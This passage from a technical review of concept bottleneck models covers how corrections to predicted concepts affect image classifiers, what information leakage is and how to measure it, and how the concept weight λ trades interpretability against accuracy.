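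To mark a concept as present, Shi and colleagues added an offset to its score. They tried offsets of half of δ, δ and twice δ, where δ is the 90th percentile of the image encoder's positive scores. This was 6.6 on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs) and 2.2 on the bird data. For comparison, they also overwrote all of an image's scores with 0s and 1s. The table gives percentages. "Fixed" is the share of wrong answers that became right, and "broken" is the share of right answers that became wrong.

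| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Fixed | Broken | Bird accuracy | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | – | – | 76.5 | – | – |
| Add 0.5δ | 87.1 | 41.1 | 2.7 | 83.2 | 60.7 | 9.9 |
| Add δ | 84.7 | 51.1 | 7.8 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 17.8 |
| Add 2δ | 77.3 | 52.8 | 17.3 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 24.5 |
| Overwrite with 0s and 1s | 49.4 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 40.1 |

The smallest offset was the best on both datasets. Larger offsets fixed just over half of the errors on ImageNet, compared with 41% for the smallest, but they fixed hardly any more on birds. They also broke many more correct answers on both datasets. With an offset of twice δ, the model was less accurate than with no corrections, even though every edit raised the score of a concept that the labels marked as present.

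Overwriting the scores did far more damage on ImageNet, because it makes every concept marked as present count equally and so removes their relative strength. The small size of 1 next to scores of 6 or 7 is not the cause, since the model rescales the whole set of scores before comparing them with each class. Shi and colleagues add that their labels miss some concepts that are in the image, and overwriting marks each of these as definitely absent. So 0 and 1 are not always the right values to write in. They suit a label predictor that learned from values in that range, but they can ruin a model that relies on differences in strength.

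An offset also avoids the problem with photograph A, because confirming a concept can only raise its score. But the offsets in this test only added evidence that a concept was present. Removing a wrongly detected concept takes a different edit. In one example, the model mistook a picture for a barbershop because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop", though no such sign was visible. Setting the barbershop class's own score for that concept to zero corrected the answer.

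The gains probably overstate what a person could achieve. The labels came from an object detector, which Shi and colleagues had search each training image only for concepts listed under that image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the offsets also gave the model a hint about the true class. As a control, they shuffled which concept each label referred to. Accuracy under the smallest offset then fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds, so the benefit depends on raising the right concepts. The hint could still explain some of the gains, because shuffling removes it too.

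### Two vectors per concept

In all the designs described so far, each concept is a single number. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, use a list of numbers, or vector, for each concept. The aim is to give f more information while still letting people correct the concepts.

For each concept i, the encoder computes two vectors of length m from the image. One, ĉᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, ĉᵢ⁻, represents it as absent. A small scoring layer, shared by all the concepts, reads both vectors and outputs a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in proportion to that probability:

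ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

The model joins the k mixed vectors end to end and passes the result to f, which is usually linear. For the bird data, with 112 concepts and vectors of length 16, f receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Training is joint, and the concept loss applies to the probabilities p̂ᵢ.

A person corrects a concept by setting its probability to 0 or 1, so the mixture becomes one of the two vectors. Suppose that for one photograph the "present" vector for black wings is (4, 1), the "absent" vector is (0, 3) and the predicted probability is 0.1. The label predictor receives 0.1 × (4, 1) + 0.9 × (0, 3) = (0.4, 2.8). If a person says that the wings are black, the probability becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (4, 1).

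This removes the need for a percentile, because the model already has a vector of sixteen numbers for each answer and the person only chooses yes or no. But the encoder computes those vectors from the image, so the same correction on photographs of two different birds passes different vectors to f.

In ordinary joint training, f mostly receives mixtures and may not learn to respond well to a pure "present" or "absent" vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore simulate corrections during training. Their procedure, RandInt, randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value 25% of the time. When it does, the task loss adjusts only the vector that matches the truth. Models trained with RandInt responded considerably better to corrections than the same models trained without it.

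RandInt was less useful for ordinary bottleneck models with one number per concept. It made corrections slightly more effective on the bird data but less effective on a dataset of faces with an incomplete concept set. In an ordinary model, it acts like a partial move towards independent training, since f receives true values more often as the chance of replacement rises.

Without corrections, the concept embedding model classified bird species with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a joint model with probabilities and 73.4% for a network of the same size trained without concept labels. Concept accuracy was similar across the concept-based models, so the gain did not come from recognising the concepts better. When the oracle corrected bird concepts, however, ordinary probability models tended to improve more than the concept embedding model, unless they were trained sequentially.

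The concept loss penalises only wrong probabilities, so it doesn't directly limit what else each pair of vectors contains. Parisini and colleagues argue that the design therefore favours accuracy over interpretability. A person checking the prediction for "black wings" sees the probability, while f uses sixteen unnamed numbers.

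## Information leakage: what a concept value carries beyond its concept

A single concept value can carry information about other concepts. Suppose a bird belongs to a certain species only if it has black wings and a red beak, and all four combinations of these concepts are equally common. The bottleneck contains only the wing concept. The encoder has learned to output 0.95 for black wings when both concepts hold, 0.55 when only the wings are black, and 0.05 otherwise. The label predictor predicts the species when this value is above 0.75.

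| Black wings | Red beak | True label | Predicted wing value | Model's answer | Answer after correcting the wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.55 | no | yes (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | 0.05 | no | no |
| no | no | no | 0.05 | no | no |

The model gets the species right in every photograph, and the wings too if values above 0.5 count as a yes. But when a person confirms that a bird without a red beak has black wings, the value rises from 0.55 to 1 and the model gets the species wrong. Replacing every wing value with the true one lowers task accuracy from 100% to 75%, the same as a model that always answers no on the species.

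The difference between 0.95 and 0.55 carried information about the beak, and the correction removed it. Concept accuracy does not detect this problem, because both values are above 0.5 and count as correct.

### Measuring the extra information

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to find out the answer. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The species label in the example is yes for one photograph in four, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits.

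Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

Mutual information is zero only when learning A does not change the probabilities of B. In the example, learning that the wings are truly black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species, while learning that they are not black leaves none. Each case covers half of the photographs, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the true wing value carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about the species. The predicted value always determines the species, so it carries the full 0.81 bits, and the extra 0.5 bits are leakage.

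Parisini and colleagues built two scores from comparisons of this kind. Leaving aside any rescaling, they are:

concepts-task leakage (CTL) = average over concepts of I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)

interconcept leakage (ICL) = average over pairs of concepts of I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

CTL measures how much more the predicted concept values reveal about the label than the true values do. ICL measures how much more the predicted values reveal about each other than the true values do. The comparison with true values is necessary because true concepts are often related. For example, birds with black wings often have black tails, and a faithful encoder should reproduce that pattern.

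Espinosa Zarlenga defines interconcept leakage slightly differently, by comparing one concept's predicted value with another concept's true value. The example also has 0.5 bits of interconcept leakage by that definition, because the predicted wing value reveals the beak's colour whenever the wings are black, even though true wing colour is independent of beak colour.

If the predicted values carry nothing beyond the true ones, both scores are zero. But a score of zero does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts properly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives scores for four designs, each from a single training run:

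| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model (predicts a distribution for each concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model (scores how well concepts and labels fit together) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model scored near zero because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept values were therefore unlikely to carry extra information, but correcting them would also be unlikely to change the label.

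The scores also compare only amounts of information, so they can miss a value that tracks the wrong concept. Suppose black wings and red beaks are equally good clues to a species, and an encoder's "black wings" value tracks red beaks instead. Its CTL is zero because it carries as much information about the species as the true "black wings" label does.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that can detect this:

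I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage can be measured as the information that the predicted concept values add about the label once all the true values are known. If the predicted "black wings" value depends on the beak, it still helps predict the label after the true wing colour is known, so the measure is positive. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their losses. They tested the method on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates usually fell when the leakage did, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. The estimates also depended on the type of classifier, so small differences between published leakage scores may not reflect real differences in leakage.

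Two other measures use accuracy instead of bits. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. In the example, that is 25 percentage points. This measure is easy to understand, but it is always zero when the true concepts determine the label, because no model can exceed 100% accuracy.

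Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the label. They predict the label from the weakest concept, then from the weakest two, and so on, once with learned values and once with true ones. A few nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the label badly, so if the learned values do much better than the true ones, they contain information beyond the concepts. The score averages the differences in performance, counting only those where the learned values do better.

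### The first demonstrations

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a case in which the true concepts carry no information. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The team removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a predictor that uses the true concepts can only guess and gets 50% right. A label predictor that used the encoder's probabilities got 69% right.

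The training was sequential, so the task loss never reached the encoder. The extra information leaked because a neural network's output varies gradually with its input. A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so even images on the same side get different probabilities, which preserve part of each image's position among the others. In this test, the "is a 4" value had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images differ most. A predictor given only that position can tell odd from even 86% of the time.

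In a second demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with two features and divided them among three mutually exclusive concepts. Predicting the label from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9%, although its encoder chose the right concept only 87.0% of the time. A network that used the features directly reached 99.3%. The three concept values kept the layout of the points almost intact, so the label predictor could use them almost as well as the original features.

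These results also limit what people can conclude from a concept model that works well. The predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be a good guide to Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not.

Joint training also encourages the encoder to leak information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values cannot separate them. But the encoder can output a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail when it recognises a cat, and do the reverse for a dog. The label predictor can then tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities.

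Encoding extra label information in a concept's probability can add very little to the concept loss. Lowering a correct concept's probability from 0.95 to 0.94 adds about 0.01 to its cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no concepts. If that change helps distinguish between two equally likely labels, it can reduce the task loss by up to 0.69. The concept weight λ has to be large for the added concept loss to outweigh that reduction.

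Mahinpei and colleagues tested joint training with a concept missing. Each example had three independent hidden numbers, and the label was yes if at least two were positive. The concepts were whether each number was positive, but the model received annotations for only the first two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random yes example above a random no example. A network given the true values of those two concepts had an AUC of 0.875, the best possible from those values alone. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999.

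The model with only two annotated concepts still predicted those two very accurately, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each of their values also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a value carrying only its own concept would have scored 0.5. Even in a model with all three concepts, each value predicted the other two with AUCs of about 0.65. In both models, the value for the first concept therefore mixes accurate information about that concept with partial information about the others.

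The team also gave the incomplete model a third value with no annotation, hoping it would take on the missing concept. In some runs it carried information about the two annotated concepts instead. Its AUC for the missing concept was 0.4, plus or minus 0.4. That average is hard to interpret because an unlabelled value can just as well be high when the concept is absent, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The two annotated values still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of about 0.69, which is stronger evidence against the idea.

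### One concept that predicts almost everything

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in models trained on the knee x-rays. For each of the ten concepts, they trained a model with only that concept in the bottleneck and compared it with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives typical errors in the arthritis grade, with the range over the ten concepts in the first column.

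| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models predicted far more accurately than the true values of their concepts did. In the most extreme case, the true value of the tenth concept gave an error of 0.80, while the joint model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, about the same as Koh and colleagues' ordinary network. The model's single concept value had in effect become a severity score labelled as the tenth concept. This happened even though the concept loss had a weight of 1, as in Koh and colleagues' work.

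Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the true concepts, which is roughly right. However, the sequential models had a lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. Most of the differences were between 0.02 and 0.09, while results varied by less than 0.01 between runs. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential training leaks too, though less. The independent models did better than the true value on six concepts and worse on two, with no clear pattern.

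The team also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output, to see which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept. For "wing pattern", both joint and independent models responded to the whole bird, and for "leg colour" the maps did not highlight the legs. This is weaker evidence of leakage, because Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models, and species-wide annotations can lead any encoder to use the whole bird.

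### What increases leakage

Besides λ, Parisini and colleagues tested three possible causes of leakage: encodings that can hold too much information, missing concepts, and label predictors that are too simple for the task.

A concept encoding with more capacity can carry more information beyond the concept itself. In a two-feature example, Mahinpei and colleagues used a sigmoid to restrict unbounded concept values to the range from 0 to 1, and task accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5%. The sigmoid didn't remove any information, but it made the information harder for the label predictor to use. Concept embedding models have even more capacity because they pass a vector for each concept. In *Measuring What Matters*, their CTL was nearly twice that of the ordinary model.

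However, extra room does not always increase leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how much concept values reveal about properties left out of the concept set, using two collections of simple images in which every property is known. On MPI3D, the concept embedding model's values removed 43% of the uncertainty about a left-out property, compared with 28% for an ordinary bottleneck model. On Shapes3D, the figures were 16% and 18%, which is no clear difference.

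Leakage increases when concepts are missing, because some useful information then has no concept value of its own. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with an incomplete concept set in 14 of 15 model classes. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports a similar effect on the bird data, using the Oracle Impurity Score, which compares how closely the learned concept values are related to each other with how closely the true values are. For a joint model with soft concepts, the score was 4.7 with all the concepts, 13.0 with a random half removed, and 16.3 with the half that best predicted the species removed.

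Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that a concept set may be incomplete if soft concepts predict the label much better than hard ones. Experts can then look for concepts to add or existing ones to split into finer categories.

A label predictor that is too simple can cause leakage even when no concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues found this in 7 of 9 model classes. An invented example shows why. The label is yes when exactly one of two concepts holds, and the label predictor can only add up the two concept values and compare the total with a threshold. With true values the totals are 0, 1 and 2, and no threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2. The encoder can solve the problem by distorting its outputs:

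| Concepts that hold | True label | Predicted values | Total | Total with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Exactly one | yes | 0.99 and 0.45 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Both | no | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1.25, the model gets every label right, and each concept value is on the correct side of 0.5. The encoder has done the part of the computation that the label predictor could not. If a person then corrects both concepts, the model predicts no when exactly one holds and yes when both do. If all four combinations are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

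Builders often choose a linear label predictor because its weights are easy to read. In joint training, these weights can give an incomplete explanation because part of the label prediction happens inside the encoder. A more flexible label predictor would reduce the incentive for the encoder to do this, but it is also better at picking up small signals such as the difference between "fur" and "tail".

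### Whether hard concepts can leak

Havasi and colleagues argue that hard concepts avoid leakage. The label predictor learns from true 0s and 1s and receives only 0s and 1s, so it cannot tell 0.95 from 0.55. Mahinpei and colleagues are more doubtful because of an experiment with meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of all possible images, and each concept recorded which side of one plane an image was on. The task was to classify images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as even or odd.

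| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that even hard concepts can encode more information than intended. Makonnen and colleagues cite this as evidence that hard concepts leak, but less than soft ones. But *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that hard concepts leak significantly more. The random-concept results contradict the survey's claim, since the soft values did better at every number of concepts.

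Part of the disagreement is about what counts as leakage. In this experiment the hard values seem to have been the concepts' true labels. If so, anything they reveal about the digit is information that the true concepts carry, and both CTL and ICL would be zero. The result still shows that concepts can predict a label without meaning anything to a person. Only the soft values' advantage over the hard ones, which reached 14 percentage points with 100 concepts, is evidence of leakage in the sense used here.

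The soft values succeed because, if an encoder summarises an image as d numbers, d different weighted sums of those numbers are usually enough to work out all of them. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that if a straight boundary can separate the classes in the original d numbers, a number of random concepts proportional to d will very probably keep them separable. As a remedy, the paper proposes a tree of small decisions, each with its own concepts. Random concepts would then have to separate the classes at every branching point, which would take many more of them.

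Hard values can also leak in the strict sense, but only when the encoder gets concepts wrong. If every predicted 0 and 1 is correct, the predictions match the true values and carry nothing extra. In the opening example, an encoder with hard outputs could mark the wings as black only when the beak is also red. The model would then get every species right, but its accuracy on wings would fall from 100% to 75%. Leakage in hard values therefore lowers concept accuracy, which builders can check, while soft values can leak without lowering it.

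Training affects how likely the encoder's mistakes are to be related to the label. Joint training can reward the encoder for mistakes that help predict the label. Havasi and colleagues train the two parts of their hard models independently, so the encoder gets no such reward, although its mistakes may still happen to be related to the label.

Their models average predictions over random draws, so some information about confidence still gets through. But the label predictor has only learned what true concepts imply. It treats an animal with fur and a tail the same way whichever probability was slightly higher, so it can't decode the signal in the cat and dog example.

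Results in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* support the view that hard values strongly limit leakage. On MPI3D, where the task was to recognise an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it, an ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time. Two designs that reduce the encoder's outputs to hard values before predicting the label were right only 24.2% of the time. Their encoders' internal values held about as much information on the property left out of the concepts as the ordinary model's did, but the label predictor couldn't use it. The drop in accuracy is large here because the concepts carry so little information about shape.

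### Penalising the extra information

Another approach keeps continuous values but discourages the encoder from putting anything extra into them. An early version, concept whitening, forces the values to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this did not stop leakage, and they could still predict each concept from the values meant for other concepts. One reason is that uncorrelated values can still share information. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely.

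Newer methods penalise information directly. They draw on the information bottleneck, the principle of learning a summary of the input that keeps only what is useful for a given purpose. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on I(x; ĉ), the total information that the concept values carry about the image, while still rewarding information about the label. The researchers tried two approximations of this objective, and the table shows their results for joint models with soft concepts on the bird data.

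| Measure | No penalty | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Concept accuracy | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Oracle Impurity Score | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, without the most predictive half of the concepts | 16.3 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| Average species accuracy over a series of corrections | 54.4% | 65.6% | 64.6% |

The penalty more than halved the impurity score and slightly improved both kinds of accuracy. It helped much less when important concepts were missing. This makes sense because information about a missing concept helps predict the label, and the method rewards information that does. In the opening example, the method would not particularly encourage removing the clue about the beak.

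With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as an oracle corrected more groups of concepts, without the dips of the unpenalised soft model. The average accuracies in the last row are also about ten percentage points higher with the penalty. However, these averages probably come from a different set-up, because an accuracy that starts at 72.7% and only rises cannot average 65.6%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

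It is also unclear why the penalty works. The researchers expected it to reduce the information that concepts carry about the image, but for the ordinary bottleneck model, they estimated that concepts carried more information with the penalty than without it. They suggest that the unpenalised model discards too much, including features that the task needs.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a stricter penalty, on I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information a value carries about the image beyond its own concept, whether or not that information helps predict the label. For yes/no concepts, the method sets a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalises the value's squared distance from that target. Two birds with black wings should then get nearly the same value for that concept, even if their beaks differ.

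The next table shows the effect of increasing the weight on this penalty. "Leakage" is the percentage by which the concept values reduce uncertainty about left-out properties once the true concepts are known.

| Penalty | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | Bird leakage | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
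| Low | 10.7 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| High | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On the two artificial datasets, the strongest penalty removed the measured leakage but also most of the task accuracy, because the concepts carry so little information about the label. On the bird dataset, task accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, and concept accuracy fell from 96.3% to 95.8%. The penalty was less effective on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

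The Shapes3D results also show how a leakage score can mislead. With the low penalty, measured leakage was 2.5%, yet the model recognised every shape, when the concepts alone allow about 30% accuracy. The score tracks the colours of the floor and walls, which were left out of the concept set. The concept values presumably carried the shape itself, which the score does not count.

Ordinary bottleneck models sometimes made more errors after an oracle corrected several concepts. Models with a low or medium penalty benefited most from corrections on the bird data and CIFAR-10, especially when the oracle corrected only some of the concepts. A stronger penalty made little difference to the gain from the first few corrections but increased the gain when the oracle corrected many concepts. On a dataset of animal photographs, where all the designs leaked little information, corrections helped each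 design about equally.

Less leakage may not be the only reason for these gains. In the penalised models, a person marks a concept as present by setting its value to 3, which the encoder was trained to output for present concepts. The ordinary models used Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, which can weaken evidence that was already correct. A fairer comparison would use better replacement values for the ordinary models. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that, with such values, some leaky models can respond well to corrections.

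## The concept weight λ: what it trades and how to set it

Builders who train jointly can also limit leakage by raising the concept weight λ, without adding any new penalty. Joint training minimises

L_Y + λ L_C

where L_Y is the task loss and L_C is the concept loss, so a larger λ keeps the predicted concept values closer to their annotations.

### The two limits

When λ is 0, the model is an ordinary network with a layer of k units. Training doesn't match any of those units to a concept such as bone spurs, so a radiologist has no meaningful value to correct.

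To see what happens as λ grows, divide the loss by λ, which does not change which model minimises it:

L_Y/λ + L_C

When λ is very large, the label loss has almost no relative weight, so the encoder g learns almost entirely from the concept loss. The concept loss does not depend on the label predictor f, so the best f is still the one that predicts the label most accurately from g's outputs. Sequential training has the same goal, and Koh and colleagues describe it as the limit of joint training as λ goes to infinity.

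That limit assumes that training minimises the loss perfectly. Otherwise, a very large λ can produce a worse label predictor than sequential training does. Suppose λ is 100 and the whole network shares one learning rate. The concept gradients are then 100 times as large as with a λ of 1, so the builder may have to cut the learning rate about a hundredfold to keep training stable. Since the gradients for f have not grown, f then learns about 100 times more slowly. The total loss is also almost entirely concept loss, so a builder who uses it to decide when to stop training may not notice that f is still poor.

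Some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. This removes most of the slowdown, but f still has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing.

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) also weights the task loss, making the objective γL_Y + λL_C. Sequential training first sets γ to 0 and trains the encoder g. It then keeps g fixed, sets γ to 1 and λ to 0, and trains the label predictor f. The paper also describes a hybrid that trains g on the concepts first and then trains both parts jointly.

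### The pull on a single concept

How large λ needs to be depends partly on what f receives. For an image in which a yes/no concept is present (c = 1), the encoder outputs a logit ℓ, and the predicted probability is ĉ = σ(ℓ). The concept loss is −ln ĉ, and its derivative with respect to ℓ is −(1 − ĉ). Training on this loss, weighted by λ, therefore pushes the logit up with strength λ(1 − ĉ).

Now suppose the task loss pulls the other way, and let t be its derivative with respect to the value f receives. If f receives the logit, the downward pull on the logit is t. If f receives the probability, the pull is tĉ(1 − ĉ), because the chain rule multiplies t by the slope of the sigmoid.

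| What f receives | Pull towards the annotation | Pull away from it | Net pull is towards the annotation when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | λ(1 − ĉ) | tĉ(1 − ĉ) | λ > tĉ |
| Logit | λ(1 − ĉ) | t | λ > t/(1 − ĉ) |

With probabilities, the factor (1 − ĉ) appears in both pulls and cancels. Since ĉ is always below 1, any λ above t is enough, however confident the encoder already is. With logits, only the pull towards the annotation fades as the prediction improves, so λ has to be larger when the encoder is more confident. When t is 1, λ has to be more than 1/0.05 = 20 at a ĉ of 0.95, and more than 100 at a ĉ of 0.99.

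If t stays at 1, the predicted probability settles at these values:

| λ | f receives the probability | f receives the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | falls towards 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | falls towards 0 |
| 1 | rises towards 1 | falls towards 0 |
| 2 | rises towards 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | rises towards 1 | 0.80 |
| 20 | rises towards 1 | 0.95 |

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of probabilities because it assumes that t is the same for both encodings. The size of t depends on the weight that f gives the concept, and a value limited to between 0 and 1 needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Going from a probability of 0.05 to 0.95 changes the probability by 0.9 but the logit by about 5.9, so a linear f needs a weight about 6.5 times as large for the probability. If t is 6.5 in the soft model, λ has to be about 6.5 instead of 1, which is still only about a third of the 20 that the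 logit model needs at a ĉ of 0.95.

The calculation also covers only the case where the two losses conflict. Often they don't, because the true concept value is also the most useful one for predicting the label. In addition, t usually shrinks as the label prediction improves.

Even when the combined losses move a concept prediction towards its annotation, the task loss affects how fast it moves. Training stops after a limited time, so images with different labels can end up with slightly different probabilities for the same concept, and f can use those differences. A large λ therefore reduces leakage in soft models but may not eliminate it.

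The calculation suggests another reason, besides harder optimisation, why Koh and colleagues' joint bird model was less accurate with probabilities than with logits at the same λ. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so for a given t it reduces the task loss's gradient on each logit to a quarter or less. The same λ therefore gives concept accuracy more weight relative to the task in the soft model. Tuning λ separately for each encoding would show how much of the accuracy difference comes from this.

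### Similar accuracy, different responses to correction

Koh and colleagues plotted their models' task error against their concept error to see how much task accuracy is lost when concept accuracy improves. On knee x-rays there was little trade-off, and the same model could do well on both. This is plausible because radiologists use these concepts to grade severity, so accurate concept values also help predict the grade. On birds there was some trade-off, as ordinary networks and joint models with a low enough λ had lower species error but higher concept error.

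The main results use the λ that gave the highest task accuracy on validation data while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

Koh and colleagues also trained a knee model with a λ of 0.01 as a control. Corrections helped their main knee models, but in the control, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. They attribute this to the control's predicted concept values aligning less well with the true concepts.

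Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 lets a task-loss gradient of the same size move a predicted concept value 100 times as far from its annotation. The knee concepts are graded, so their loss is d², where d is the difference between the predicted and annotated values. Weighted by λ, this loss has a gradient of 2λd, which balances a task-loss gradient of size t when d = t/(2λ).

Concept accuracy and task accuracy do not always reveal this kind of problem. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost the same accuracy on both. They then corrected every concept and measured how far task accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concept values. The table gives accuracies as percentages and the shortfall in percentage points.

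| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 |
| 2D shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| 2D shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| Artificial numbers | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Artificial numbers | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |

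Both models of 3D shapes got essentially every concept and label right. But the one with the lower λ got only about a third of the labels right after an oracle corrected all its concepts. Almost all of those corrections kept the same yes-or-no answer and only replaced a probability with a 0 or 1, which removed the extra information that f had been using.

The models in the last pair have the same λ and differ only in encoding. The logit model's poor result fits the calculation above, in which a λ of 5 keeps a soft value close to its annotation but doesn't do the same for a logit. The values used to replace the corrected logits may also have contributed, since a definite yes or no has no natural logit.

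### The range of λ with the least leakage

Parisini and colleagues also measured leakage over a wide range of λ, using artificial data, bird photographs and images of skin lesions. Their two scores, CTL and ICL, compare the information in the predicted concept values with the information in the true ones. At low values of λ, leakage was high and about equal in soft and logit models. It fell as λ rose, then levelled off above zero. It levelled off at a higher value in logit models than in soft ones on every dataset, and raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models.

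A floor above zero is what one would expect if a very large λ approximates sequential training, since sequential models leak too.

Very high values of λ, usually from about 10 upwards, caused new problems. On the artificial numbers, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. In soft models of 3D shapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues suggest that the concept loss was so strong that the models learned the task poorly. That explains the failed runs better than it explains the renewed leakage. They used Adam, so slow updates to the label predictor are unlikely to be the main cause of either problem.

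They conclude that each type of model has its own range of λ in which leakage is lowest. These ranges can be far apart. A λ of 0.1 was enough for corrections to work fully in a soft model of 3D shapes, while a λ of 5 was not enough in the logit model of artificial numbers.

### Why a value of λ does not transfer

Copying λ from another paper is risky, partly because researchers can combine the concept losses in different ways. Koh and colleagues' formula and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* both sum the loss over all k concepts, but researchers can also average the losses. A weight of λ on the sum equals a weight of kλ on the average.

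| Koh and colleagues' model | λ on the sum | Concepts | Equivalent weight on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knees, main joint model | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Knees, control | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Birds, joint model | 0.01 | 112 | 1.12 |

The bird model and the knee control both use a λ of 0.01, but the average concept loss has about 11 times as much weight in the bird model. Someone who reused the bird model's λ for knees would get the knee control, which corrections made worse.

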